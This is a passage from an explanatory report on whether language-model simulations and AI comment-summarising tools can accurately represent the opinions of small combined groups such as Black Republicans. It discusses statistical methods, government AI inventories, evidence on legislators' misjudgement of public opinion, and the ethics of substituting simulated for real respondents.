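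MRP handles the same trade-off by learning from the data how much information groups should share. Howard Kim tested whether simulated answers could improve it, using two sets of simulated Koreans, one from Google's Gemini and one from EXAONE, a Korean model. In the hardest test, the study removed all real respondents in one group, such as women in their twenties, and estimated that group's views from the remaining respondents. It used the simulated answers in three ways.

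The simplest was to treat the simulated figure as a starting guess and let real answers update it:

estimate = (y + k × p₀) / (n + k)

Here y is the number of people who use a service among n real respondents in the group, p₀ is the simulated share and k sets how much weight p₀ gets. With no real respondents in the group, y and n are zero and the estimate is p₀. The average error was then 14.4 points, whether the study had 50 or 800 respondents from other groups. Using the overall average for the missing group instead reduced the error to 12.1 points when the study had 800.

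Another method measured the simulation's bias in the observed groups, fit a straight line to that bias by age, and subtracted the predicted bias from the simulated estimate for the missing group. With EXAONE and 50 respondents, this had an error of 9.5 points, compared with 11.1 for MRP. The advantage was not consistent enough to count under the study's preregistered rule. It was gone at 100 respondents, and at 800 MRP alone had an error of 4.6 points.

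The best results came from adding the simulated figures to MRP as one more predictor. The regression then uses the observed groups to estimate how much weight to give the simulation's ranking of groups, and can discard its overall level. Adding Gemini's answers reduced the error for missing groups from 11.1 to 8.3 points with 50 respondents, and by 0.9 points with 800. With EXAONE's answers, the improvement was under a point at every sample size. Howard Kim built this version after seeing the main results, so another study needs to confirm its results.

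This is the most promising evidence that a language model can help with a group that a survey has missed, but the test was easier than the case of Black Republicans because media use varies strongly with age and the data still included people of the same age and the other sex. Weighting also cannot make up for people missing from the simulation. The source of the personas had nobody under 19, so 19-year-olds stood in for a survey group aged 10 to 19.

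### Training models on survey answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of the task, instead of correcting its output. Suh and four colleagues trained models on the share of each American subgroup that chose each answer to thousands of questions (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, 2025). They reported up to 46% less error than their baselines, and improvements on surveys and subgroups absent from the training data.

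A model can do fairly well on a subgroup absent from its training data by learning the population's answers better, so such a subgroup is not necessarily a hard case. A convincing test for Black women would train a model on data about Black people and about women, withhold every figure for Black women, and compare the model's estimate with the sum of the actual differences for Black people and for women.

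Fine-tuned models may also be less accurate than methods that use a little data from the survey being estimated. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) compared Suh's fine-tuned model with a small set of prompted agents, weighted to match real answers. On subgroups in a survey it was not trained on, the fine-tuned model had an error of 0.025. The agents' errors were between 0.009 and 0.013 when the researchers had set the weights using another wave of the same survey.

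*AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) reports results by race for a fine-tuned version of Alpaca-7B, a small open model. It measures the chance that the model scores a person who holds an opinion above one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.872 for White respondents, 0.854 for Black respondents and 0.849 for others. Matrix factorisation, which predicts missing answers from patterns in the other answers and reads no text, scored only 0.011 to 0.013 lower in each group. The paper breaks down its results by only one trait at a time.

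A team with limited human data has to decide how much of it to use for fine-tuning. In the health survey, Krsteski and colleagues found the lowest bias when they used 20% of the responses for fine-tuning and 80% to correct the model's output. That split suits national estimates, but with 30 members of a group, it would leave six people for fine-tuning and 24 for the correction.

### Predicting answers to new questions

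Surveys record many opinions per person, which could help a model predict an opinion that a survey left out. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Taiwanese election survey. Three open models received each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and predicted their answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, both sets of questions came from the same survey.

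| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Ordinary regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, a standard machine-learning method, had the advantage of training on about 960 respondents' answers to the target questions. The language models had no such examples, but their prompts included the population's real distribution of answers to each target question. A pollster asking a new question would not have that distribution, which is usually the first thing a client wants.

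Predicting Taiwanese voters' views from age, gender and education alone was only 0.4 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Most of the useful information came from the voters' previous answers, so a researcher studying a small group must already have interviewed its members at length. On Taiwan's most divisive question, independence or unification with China, the language models matched 23% of answers and the random forest matched 56%. Ku and colleagues report no results for subgroups.

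### Interviewing more people

A pollster can also find more Black Republicans with an oversample, which includes more members of a group than its share of the population would call for. The pollster then gives each of them less weight in the national totals. In October 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,912 Black adults, 1,025 from its own panel and 2,887 from a panel run by the polling firm Ipsos.

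The extra interviews cut the margin of error for Black adults roughly in half, from 3.1 points to 1.6, or from 4.3 to 2.2 with a design effect of 2. The extra interviews matter more for combined groups. If a tenth of the Black respondents were or leaned Republican, Pew's own panel would have included about 100 Black Republicans, with a margin of 10 points. The full sample would have included about 390, with a margin of 5 points, or 7 with the design effect. Real answers from these respondents reflect any interaction between race and party, which neither an additive regression nor a shared correction can capture.

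The cost of a poll depends heavily on how the pollster finds people. Verasight's figure is $65,000 to $70,000 for 15,000 interviews, or about $4.50 each. At that price, interviewing three more people, the equivalent of what prediction-powered inference gains in the example, would cost about $14. Going from 30 Black Republicans to 300 would cost about $1,200 and reduce the margin of error from 18 points to 6. Rare groups cost more to reach, and high-quality panels charge more per interview, but even at ten times the price, the additional interviews would cost about $12,000.

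The number of people available to interview can limit an oversample more than money does. A panel that yields thirty Black Republicans per wave may not have another 270 to invite, which is why oversamples often draw on a second panel. Combining panels is risky because people who join one may differ from those who join another. Extra interviews also don't correct for the absence of Black Republicans who refuse all surveys.

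*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) presents a method for dividing a set number of human answers among questions before fieldwork begins. An agency with a fixed budget could divide interviews among groups in a similar way. It could rely on MRP where past surveys show that the separate effects of each identity on opinion add together, and save the oversample for groups where they may not.

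## How governments and campaigns use simulated or machine-summarised opinion

Government agencies mostly use language models on comments that people have written, and seldom on invented respondents. Most of the evidence on combined identities, however, concerns invented respondents. Suppose an agency proposes to close a ferry route and receives 1,000 comments. Officials could use a model in three ways:

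- **Simulation.** They ask the model how Black women aged 18 to 34 would answer a question about the ferry, although nobody in that group has answered it.
- **Summarising.** The model reads the 1,000 comments and groups them by concern, such as fares or access to a hospital.
- **Estimation.** They work out the group's support from other data, such as past surveys, census tables or social media posts. The model might label the posts, as it did for Cerina and Duch.

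In a simulation, the model generates the opinions, so a built-in assumption, such as that women oppose the closure more than men do in every racial group, directly affects the results. When a model summarises comments, people have already stated their opinions. If a Black woman writes that she drives to the hospital anyway, the model can report her view without relying on assumptions about Black women, and it usually has no information identifying her as one. The summary can still omit her letter, merge her point with a more common one or add something she never wrote.

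Kim and colleagues warn that officials who summarise public input with AI may report that "the public supports X" when support varies by race, gender and ideology. That may be true, but they tested models only on simulating opinion, not on summarising comments, so the gender error in their climate data is not evidence for it.

The two kinds of error could overlap when a tool has to interpret tone. Software that tags comments as positive or negative might tag the same sentence differently if it were signed with a different name. An agency could easily test this by changing only the names on a set of letters and checking whether the tags or summaries change.

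Even a flawless summary of public comments is not an estimate of public opinion, because people choose whether to comment and those who do often feel strongly. If 30 of the 40 Black women who comment on a ferry closure oppose it, that 75% is not a reliable estimate of opposition among Black women in general.

### What US agencies have built

US federal agencies list their uses of AI in a yearly inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 entries a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The White House Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) covered 37 agencies, so part of the increase may come from more agencies reporting.

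The table lists five tools for public comments. Two are from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which describes them in *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* and *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*. Two are from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and appear in a law firm's review of the agency's 2025 inventory, *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026). The fifth, from an Energy Department laboratory, was in beta testing with several agencies when Route Fifty published *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025).

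| Agency | What the tool does | Listed status |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, Administration for Children and Families | Tags comments by topic, sentiment and intent, and drafts summaries by topic | Retired, February 2024 |
| HHS, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Groups similar comments to help staff review them | In development |
| EPA, Region 8 | Summarises comments and drafts replies | Pilot |
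| EPA | Picks out "substantive material" in comments on proposed rules | Pre-deployment |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, CommentNEPA | Extracts concerns, groups and summarises them, and helps answer them | Beta testing, August 2025 |

According to the CDC's entry, staff read every comment after the tool has grouped them, so a comment in the wrong group still reaches a person. A tool that summarises comments and drafts the replies is riskier, because an official who works from the summary may never see what it left out. US agencies have to respond to significant points raised in comments on a proposed rule, even if only one person raises them. A summary can therefore get the percentages roughly right and still omit a point the agency has to answer.

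The CDC may already be using a generative AI tool to analyse comments, rather than still developing one, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of a news story.

Some government staff use a chatbot to analyse public comments. Erickson presented interviews with state and federal employees to the Chesapeake Bay Program's scientific and technical advisory committee (STAC, 2026). Some had pasted comments into a chatbot, asked for themes and compared the result with their own analysis. Others used the summary and sentiment features in their comment software. One interviewee used AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find the passages worth reading, rather than having it read the letters for them.

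Staff also asked chatbots for summaries by type of commenter, such as what environmental groups said and how much they differed. Of these uses, this comes closest to estimating a group's opinion. It works because environmental groups identify themselves in their letters. Officials seldom know which letters came from Black women or young conservative Hispanic men, so they cannot request the same summary for those groups.

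### The claim about seven agencies

Kim and colleagues write that at least seven federal agencies were using AI on public comments as of 2024. They name two tools, the Energy Department's CALLM (Climate Action through Large Language Models) and the Interior Department's PCAT, which they expand as Pragmatic Context Assessment Tool. They do not list the seven agencies, and they cite only the 2024 inventory as a whole.

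Official documents support only the weaker claim that several agencies had built such tools or were working on them. HHS had retired one of its two tools by then and was still developing the other. In its September 2024 AI compliance plan, the Department of the Interior (2024) said its work with other agencies to improve the processing of public comments was still in development. The EPA tools in the table come from the following year's inventory.

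The two named examples are also doubtful. Kim and colleagues describe CALLM as being for climate resilience planning, which is not the same as analysing comments. They expand PCAT as "Pragmatic Context Assessment Tool", which is also the name of a questionnaire about obstacles to change in health-care organisations, so the expansion may be wrong. The count of seven and their claim that PCAT processes millions of comments are best treated as unconfirmed.

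Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that environmental attorneys found it hard to learn how, when and why agencies use AI tools.

### How a summary loses a rare concern

CommentNEPA is the only tool in the table with a published accuracy test. NEPA is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. A single project can draw thousands of letters, each of which may raise several concerns.

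The laboratory's first attempt, in April 2024, used single prompts to have a model pick out the comments in a letter and sort them into categories. The model was inconsistent about where a comment began and ended, and the categories were not always useful. CommentNEPA instead divides the work into small steps. It summarises each letter and extracts the concerns, with a supporting quotation for each. It then clusters and summarises the concerns and helps staff answer them (PNNL, 2025). Users can trace each concern back to its letter and correct mistakes.

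PNNL compared the tool with experts on 250 letters and found a precision of about 78% and a recall of about 20%:

precision = correct extractions / everything the tool extracted

recall = correct extractions / everything the experts marked

If the experts had marked 1,000 concerns, the tool would have found 200 of them and missed 800. It would also have extracted about 56 passages that the experts had not marked (200 / 0.78 ≈ 256 passages in total). Some of the misses may be less serious than they appear, because combining two neighbouring points into one lowers recall without losing much content. The result is for one version of the tool, and newer models may do much better.

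Low recall hurts rare concerns most, even when the tool treats every letter alike. If it finds each mention of a concern with probability r, and k letters mention the concern, then

chance of finding it at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^k

| Letters that mention the concern | Recall of 20% | Recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99% |
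| 20 | 99% | over 99% |

In the ferry example, suppose 20 letters complain about fares and one, from a disabled woman, points out that the replacement bus has no wheelchair ramp. With a recall of 20%, the tool will almost certainly report the fares and will probably miss the ramp. This can happen even if the tool has no bias against disabled women, because small groups with distinctive problems write few letters about them. The formula also assumes that misses are random. If the tool tends to skip unusual wording or unfamiliar subjects, the chance that it picks up the ramp complaint is below 20%. Even if it does, the complaint could still be lost later if the tool files it under a general heading such as "bus service".

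In 2024, Yusen Zhang and colleagues published an evaluation of nine language models on social media posts, product reviews and transcripts. They checked whether summaries covered the perspectives of different groups in proportion to the original texts. Both the models' summaries and those written by people underrepresented some groups. An agency should therefore compare its tool's summaries with those its staff or contractors write under the same deadline.

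To measure how many of a combined group's concerns a summary omits, an agency would need to know commenters' demographics, which it could request on an optional form. If the summary included half of 100 concerns raised by Black women, that 50% recall would have a margin of error of about 10 points, or somewhat more if several concerns came from the same letter. That is precise enough to reveal a large difference from other commenters.

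The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an advocacy group, argues in *AI is entering federal permitting* that PermitAI, a set of tools that includes comment sorting, relies on old environmental reviews. These may have dealt badly with Tribal consultation or with people who live by hunting and fishing, and a model could repeat their mistakes. This concern is serious for software that drafts new reviews from old ones, but less so for comment sorting, where the input is the comments themselves.

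### Consult

The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Consult for analysing free-text answers to official consultations. A language model proposes a list of themes based on the answers to a question. Officials check and edit the list, and the model then assigns each answer to the themes it fits. Officials can add a missing theme, but only if they have read enough of the answers to notice that it is missing.

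Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses. Scottish officials also reviewed every response by hand. The UK government announced the results in May 2025. It acknowledged that people also disagree with each other about themes, and said the differences between Consult and the officials had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

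A tool can rank themes correctly even when it misses many responses from a small group. Suppose 900 responses mention safety, 600 mention cost and 40, mostly from young Asian women, mention a treatment's poor results on darker skin. If the tool misses half of the 40, the third theme falls to 20 responses but still ranks third. The announcement described agreement across all responses, without separate figures for groups of respondents. Where a consultation form asks for age, sex and ethnicity, officials could calculate those figures from the responses they have already sorted by hand.

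### Simulated respondents in government and politics

Few public bodies, if any, have documented using simulated respondents to make policy. Kim and colleagues name no federal agency that simulates opinion, and they describe only simulated samples made by researchers. None of the five tools in the table simulates respondents.

Campaigns have a stronger motive than governments to simulate opinion, because they need quick answers about narrow groups and do not have to publish their methods. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, about *Fake Plastic Voters*, a 2025 preprint on when political parties may use simulated focus groups. Novelli's team produced rules that depend on the purpose of the focus group, the risk of the decision and how closely the simulation resembles real voters.

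Novelli argues that a party should not use a simulation at all to understand how people feel about an issue, because much of what a focus group reveals lies in silences, embarrassment and body language. A party testing a message or a position may use one if little depends on the result, as in internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to join an alliance.

Simulated voters range from personas that a chatbot invents on request to digital twins of actual people. Novelli considers invented personas the weakest because models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and in politics outliers often influence everyone else. Digital twins are closer to real voters but raise legal problems and need more computing. The compromise is a synthetic population that has the same mix of traits as the electorate without copying any individual.

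Accuracy tests give less reason for confidence in the upper end of that range. Pew's digital twins estimated public opinion poorly despite their detailed records. Matching the electorate's traits does not guarantee accurate opinions either. A campaign that wants to learn about young conservative Hispanic men would therefore need to compare either kind of simulation's answers with those of real people in that group.

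Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas that traditional focus groups were also unrepresentative, because they excluded the poor and the rich and included too many White and middle-class people. In August 2026, she expected a couple of important Senate campaigns to experiment with synthetic voters in that year's midterms, and much wider interest in the 2028 presidential race. Karpas does not identify a campaign that had already used them. Verasight's simulation of 14 Senate races was not campaign use, because the polling firm was testing its own method.

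### Which rules apply

In the United States, the main federal rules are in M-25-21, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum from April 2025. It requires safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight, but only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Comment tools have generally fallen outside that category. The EPA reasons that its Region 8 pilot is not the principal basis for any decision. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses. HHS classed both its comment tools as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, the two categories used before "high-impact".

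FedScoop reports that high-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for the two older categories in 2024. The number of these uses still rose, from about 280 to about 430, because the inventory doubled. The criteria changed between the two years, so the lower share does not show that agencies were using AI more cautiously.

The inventory form that HHS completed asks which demographic variables the AI uses as inputs, and HHS answered "N/A" for both tools. The form does not ask about accuracy by group, so an agency could truthfully give that answer even if its tool missed far more of what Black women write than of what White men write.

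Courts may require more of agencies than the memorandum does. Former officials quoted in the news digest warn that judges could overturn rules that agencies developed with AI. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency has to give a reasoned explanation for a rule, and it would struggle to do so if its software had dropped an important objection. Agencies usually reply that a person checks the output, but Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". On the CommentNEPA figures, a reviewer who checks only the extracted concerns has no way to notice the 80% that are missing, though they can catch the 22% that are wrong.

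UK departments must publish records of their significant algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record covers what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified. The department decides which groups to examine, and the standard does not require accuracy figures for combined groups such as Asian women.

Professional codes are no stricter on this point. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose a survey's question wording, population, sample selection, weighting, sample size and precision. Its 2021 code assumes that respondents are people, and a margin of error for a thousand simulated voters would be misleading for the reasons already given. In 2024 ESOMAR, an international market research association, published 20 questions for buyers of AI-based services,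 including questions about how a supplier validates its output and its models' limitations. A careful buyer could use them to request accuracy figures for Black women, but a supplier could answer all 20 while giving only an overall accuracy figure.

Pew, which does not report simulated answers as public opinion, holds itself to a stricter standard than either code.

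## What wrong group estimates do to policy decisions

A wrong estimate affects a group only if an official sees it, believes it and acts on it in a way that makes a difference to the group. Researchers have tested only the first part of this sequence for simulated estimates about combined groups.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model's figure for the group is wrong | Many comparisons with surveys, though fewer for combined groups |
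| An official looks at the figure | Experiments with real polls only |
| The official believes it | Experiments with real polls only, with little effect |
| The belief changes a decision | One experiment on recorded votes, using a real poll of whole districts |
| The decision helps or harms the group | No test with simulated estimates |

Simulated figures can enter policy debate unnoticed. An Axios story on maternal health policy mentioned "findings" that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026) recounts that these findings came from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru, which the story did not originally mention. Axios later added an editor's note. A legislator's aide who read the first version would have had little reason to doubt that people had answered the questions.

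### How legislators respond to real polls

A poll changed how legislators in New Mexico voted. The state had a budget surplus in 2008, and the governor's proposals for a special summer session included a one-time tax rebate. Two political scientists, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

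The results described whole districts. The sample averages about 150 people in each of the state's 70 House districts, with a margin of error of 8 points. A typical district would have had about 35 Hispanic women, with a margin of 17 points, and one or two Black women.

A later experiment had far less effect. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to a website with estimates of their constituents' opinions. In the first of two studies, each legislator could see figures on four of eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. The researchers assigned half of the legislators figures for their own district and the other half, as a placebo, figures only for their region of the country.

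After three rounds of emails and one of phone calls, 11% had logged in. Democrats were more likely to log in than Republicans (14% versus 8%), although earlier research had found larger errors among Republicans. In the second study, only 2.3% logged in.

The legislators who did log in were no better at estimating their constituents' opinions afterwards. In the first study, their guesses were off by an average of 17.5 points on issues where they could see district figures, 15.8 where they could see regional figures and 17.9 where they had no figures. None of these differences was statistically significant.

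This is weak evidence that polls never change legislators' beliefs. Only 22% of those who logged in answered the follow-up survey, which leaves about 57 people (2,346 × 0.11 × 0.22). The study could reliably detect only reductions in error of 40% or more, and its results are compatible with a reduction of a third.

### Why the two experiments differ

The website did little for legislatures as a whole because interest was low. But even the legislators who logged in stayed as wrong as before, which low interest cannot explain because the comparison covers only them.

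The choice of issues is a likely reason. Few New Mexico legislators probably had firm beliefs about what their district thought of a one-time rebate, and they were about to vote on it. Abortion and gun control are long-running national disputes, and most legislators already have a position and a party line on them. Kalla and Porter suggested that legislators may care mainly about their most influential constituents, or see themselves as part of a national contest between the parties.

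The experiments also measured different things. The New Mexico study used recorded votes, while the website study used a survey that began two weeks after the last invitation. In that survey, legislators said they would vote with a clear majority of their district about 80% of the time, whether or not they had seen its opinions. A legislator who guesses 60% support when the truth is 85% may still vote with the majority. When an agency ranks groups by support, a much smaller error can change the order.

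The experiments suggest that opinion data influence officials most on obscure questions, which they know little about. Models also do worst on these questions. Morris and colleagues call models "severely lacking" on novel questions, and in Verasight's first test the model overstated support for a zoning proposal by 31 points. A simulated poll about zoning might therefore be badly wrong and still sway officials more than a fairly accurate one about gun control.

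Experiments on officials' other beliefs have mixed results. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, by Druckman, Kang and colleagues, reports the effect described in its title. Adam Thal said on a Niskanen Center podcast that he found politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting the mistake does not change the politicians' opinions. The first study is closer to a test of group estimates, but it concerned people in the other party, a group defined by one trait.

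### What officials believe without a model

A model's error matters less if an official would otherwise have made a larger one. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked roughly 1,800 state legislators and candidates in 2014 what share of their district agreed with various policies. They compared the guesses with a national survey of 56,200 people.

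| Policy | Real support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they think may be in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

Politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on all seven policies in the study, by an average of 13.5 points. Both Democrats and Republicans made this mistake, though Republicans accounted for more of it. Politicians mostly knew which districts were more liberal, but overestimated how conservative nearly all of them were. Later interviews with 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland found the same bias.

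Congressional staff are no better informed. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, in August 2016. Over 80% said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated it for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

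Only 9.6% of the invited aides took part, although those who did resembled senior staff in general on most of the characteristics the researchers checked. The comparison also relies on estimates of district opinion, which have errors too. The researchers allowed for 7 points of uncertainty in those estimates, and 72% of the aides were wrong by more than that on the carbon question.

Both teams suspect that officials misjudge the public partly because of whom they hear from. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office to express an opinion. Congressional offices log letters, calls and emails, count how many support or oppose a bill, and often use the counts in their recommendations. A language model that summarised these messages perfectly would still reproduce the skew in who sends them. In an experiment within the staff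 survey, aides were also more likely to consider a letter representative of constituents if it came from a business than if it came from an ordinary constituent.

Unelected officials, who run most agencies, have a related bias. On the same podcast, Alexander Furnas reported that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

### Comparing a model with an official

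Judging by the published numbers, the model seems more accurate than legislators. FlowingData notes that the model's average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points in Verasight's first test. Legislators who had seen no figures were off by about 18 points even for their whole district.

These numbers come from different tasks, however. Verasight asked about the president, a subject on which pollsters publish results every week, while the legislators estimated opinion on specific policies in a single district. A model that had memorised national polls would probably estimate opinion on background checks much more accurately than most politicians. The model's error on the zoning proposal was nearly as large as the politicians' average error on background checks.

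It is unknown how accurately officials estimate the views of combined groups. Broockman and Skovron asked only about districts as a whole, and they encouraged other researchers to ask about groups within them. A fair comparison would have officials and a model answer the same questions about the same groups, such as Black women or young conservative Hispanic men, then check both sets of estimates against a large survey.

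A model could also make an official's view of the whole population more accurate while misleading them about the groups within it. Most of the congressional aides underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide, and the models in the climate study slightly overestimated climate concern on average. An aide who consulted such a model might correctly conclude that constituents care more than expected, but also come away with the false belief that Black women care more than Black men.

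If twenty agencies used the same model, all twenty would also get the same wrong idea about a group, and their mistakes would not cancel out as many independent mistakes would. Broockman and Skovron argue that officials' mistakes do not cancel out across a legislature either, because the same kinds of people contact politicians everywhere.

### A ranking that picks the wrong group

In a hypothetical county with 400,000 adults, the housing agency plans a home insulation scheme and has $200,000 for outreach, which it will spend on the group with the lowest support. It uses a model to estimate support among White women, White men, Black women and Black men. The model's estimates are 2 points higher for women than for men in both racial groups. In reality, White women are 4 points more supportive than White men, but Black women are 4 points less supportive than Black men.

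| Group | Adults | Real support | Model's estimate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 150,000 | 62% | 61% | −1 |
| White men | 150,000 | 58% | 59% | +1 |
| Black women | 50,000 | 54% | 57% | +3 |
| Black men | 50,000 | 58% | 55% | −3 |

The agency funds outreach to Black men, even though support is lowest among Black women. It can't detect the error from overall support, which is 59% in both columns. The model's estimates for women (60%), men (58%), White adults (60%) and Black adults (56%) are also exactly right.

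No estimate is off by more than 3 points, which most buyers would consider excellent. The damage comes from the agency's rule that one group gets everything. Suppose the agency instead divided the money in proportion to the number of people in each group who do not support the scheme. With accurate figures, Black women would get

$200,000 × 23,000 / 164,000 ≈ $28,000

With the model's figures, they would get about $26,200 under this rule, which is $1,800 less than with the correct figures. If only the lowest-ranked group got funding, the same error would cost them the whole $200,000.

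A small poll would not reliably prevent the mistake. A poll of 50 Black women and 50 Black men would rank the two groups correctly only about two times in three. Interviewing 1,200 people in each group would raise that to about 98% of the time. Simulating more people would not help, because it would only repeat the model's assumption.

Adding up accurate single-identity figures would not help here either. The population figure is 59%. Black adults are 3 points below it and women are 1 point above it, so addition gives 57% for Black women, the same as the model's estimate. Addition works well for most combined groups, but it fails when the gender difference reverses in one racial group. If past surveys suggest such a reversal, the agency needs to interview enough people in both groups before it ranks them.

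### The argument from climate research

Kim and colleagues argue that such errors spread through climate policy. Researchers who use simulated samples may build theories on a model's assumptions. Staff who use AI to summarise public input may miss differences between groups, and agencies may then believe they have consulted everyone because they have "analyzed all public comments". Kim and colleagues also say that outreach based on the idea that women always care more about the climate will miss Black conservative men.

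All of these effects on policy are inferred, because the team compared simulated answers with survey answers and did not observe an agency reading an estimate, choosing whom to consult or changing a policy. They acknowledge this indirectly by calling for field studies of whether agencies check AI summaries for such errors or accept them uncritically. The evidence about real people is also limited, because the survey included so few Black respondents.

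The effect on outreach also depends on what the outreach is for. Suppose a model underestimates Black conservative men's concern about the climate. An agency that wants to mobilise people who already care will probably overlook them, as Kim and colleagues predict, while one that wants to persuade the unconcerned will spend too much on them, as the housing agency did with Black men. Working out who loses from an error therefore requires knowing the agency's purpose as well as the direction of the error.

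Wrong estimates also affect consultation and policy design, and they do the most harm when they lead an agency not to consult a group. If an agency overestimates support for a scheme among Black women, it may decide it doesn't need to meet with them, and so never hear that the scheme excludes renters. If it underestimates their support, it may hold extra meetings and still learn something useful.

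Researchers could test the argument directly by giving officials a realistic outreach budget and randomly assigning them to see accurate group figures, a model's figures or no figures. Comparing how the officials divide the money would show whether the figures affect their decisions, but not whether the outreach does any good.

### Asking people and predicting them

Some critics object to simulated opinion even when it is accurate. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center says that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do differently. She thinks AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people essential to polling.

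Even a model that had matched the polls on every past question, for every combined group, could miss a recent change in opinion. A rent increase or a bad experience at a clinic could change what Black women in one city think this month, and the model would reflect that change only if someone had already recorded it. Officials could not tell from the model's past record whether opinion had changed, so they would have to ask people.

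A model can surprise officials in a more limited way, by reproducing what people told earlier surveys. For example, politicians who believe that half of their district supports background checks would learn something from a model trained on polls about the issue.

Many real respondents to Verasight's zoning question said they did not know, an answer that no simulated respondent gave. A large undecided group could be a reason for an agency to delay a decision and explain the proposal.

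eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* raises the related worry that fast and cheap simulations will displace real participation instead of adding to it. It warns that synthetic publics will fail "confidently and persuasively". *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) draws on records from a public deliberation in South Korea about two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers conclude that their results argue against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

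Consent is a harder issue. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, a commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, asks how people would feel if an agency told them it had used a model to predict their views instead of seeking them. Many would wonder whether anyone had heard them at all. The commentary adds that simulations built from sensitive personal data raise questions of privacy and accountability.

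Requiring consent from everyone an estimate describes would be too strict, however, because a poll of 1,000 adults also describes millions of people who never agreed to take part. A good poll gives nearly everyone a chance of being selected and lets those selected refuse. Multilevel regression weakens this link between an estimate and the people it describes when it estimates opinion in a group with no respondents, and simulation can remove the link altogether. The difference is one of degree, but a small combined group may have thirty members answering for themselves in a poll and none in a simulation.

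Simulated opinion might also change real opinion, though no experiment cited here tests this. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a campaign researcher, told Karpas that leaders who learn what the public thinks from AI may reflect those views back to the public, creating a reality with "artificiality" at its core. If a campaign told young Hispanic voters, based on a simulation, that people like them opposed a policy, some might come to oppose it, and a later poll would seem to confirm the simulation.

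### Polls miss people too

Defenders of simulation can reply that real polls fall short of this ideal. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in surveys, which anyone can join online, have produced wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviours. Some respondents give false answers to finish quickly and collect the reward, and they tend to say "yes" or "approve". Random sampling is more reliable but more expensive, and a badly weighted poll can still be very inaccurate.

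For combined groups such as young Black women, a cheap opt-in poll could be worse than a good simulation, because careless respondents who falsely claim to belong to a small group may outnumber its real members. Even if only 20 of 1,000 respondents falsely claim to be young Black women and 30 really are, 40% of the answers attributed to that group are worthless.

But researchers can't use a bad poll to check a simulation, because they need reliable answers from real young Black women to compare with the simulated ones. A careful poll of a small group at least reports a wide margin of error, so officials can see how little they know. Oversampling the group is therefore a better remedy than simulating its answers.

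### Groups that nobody has polled

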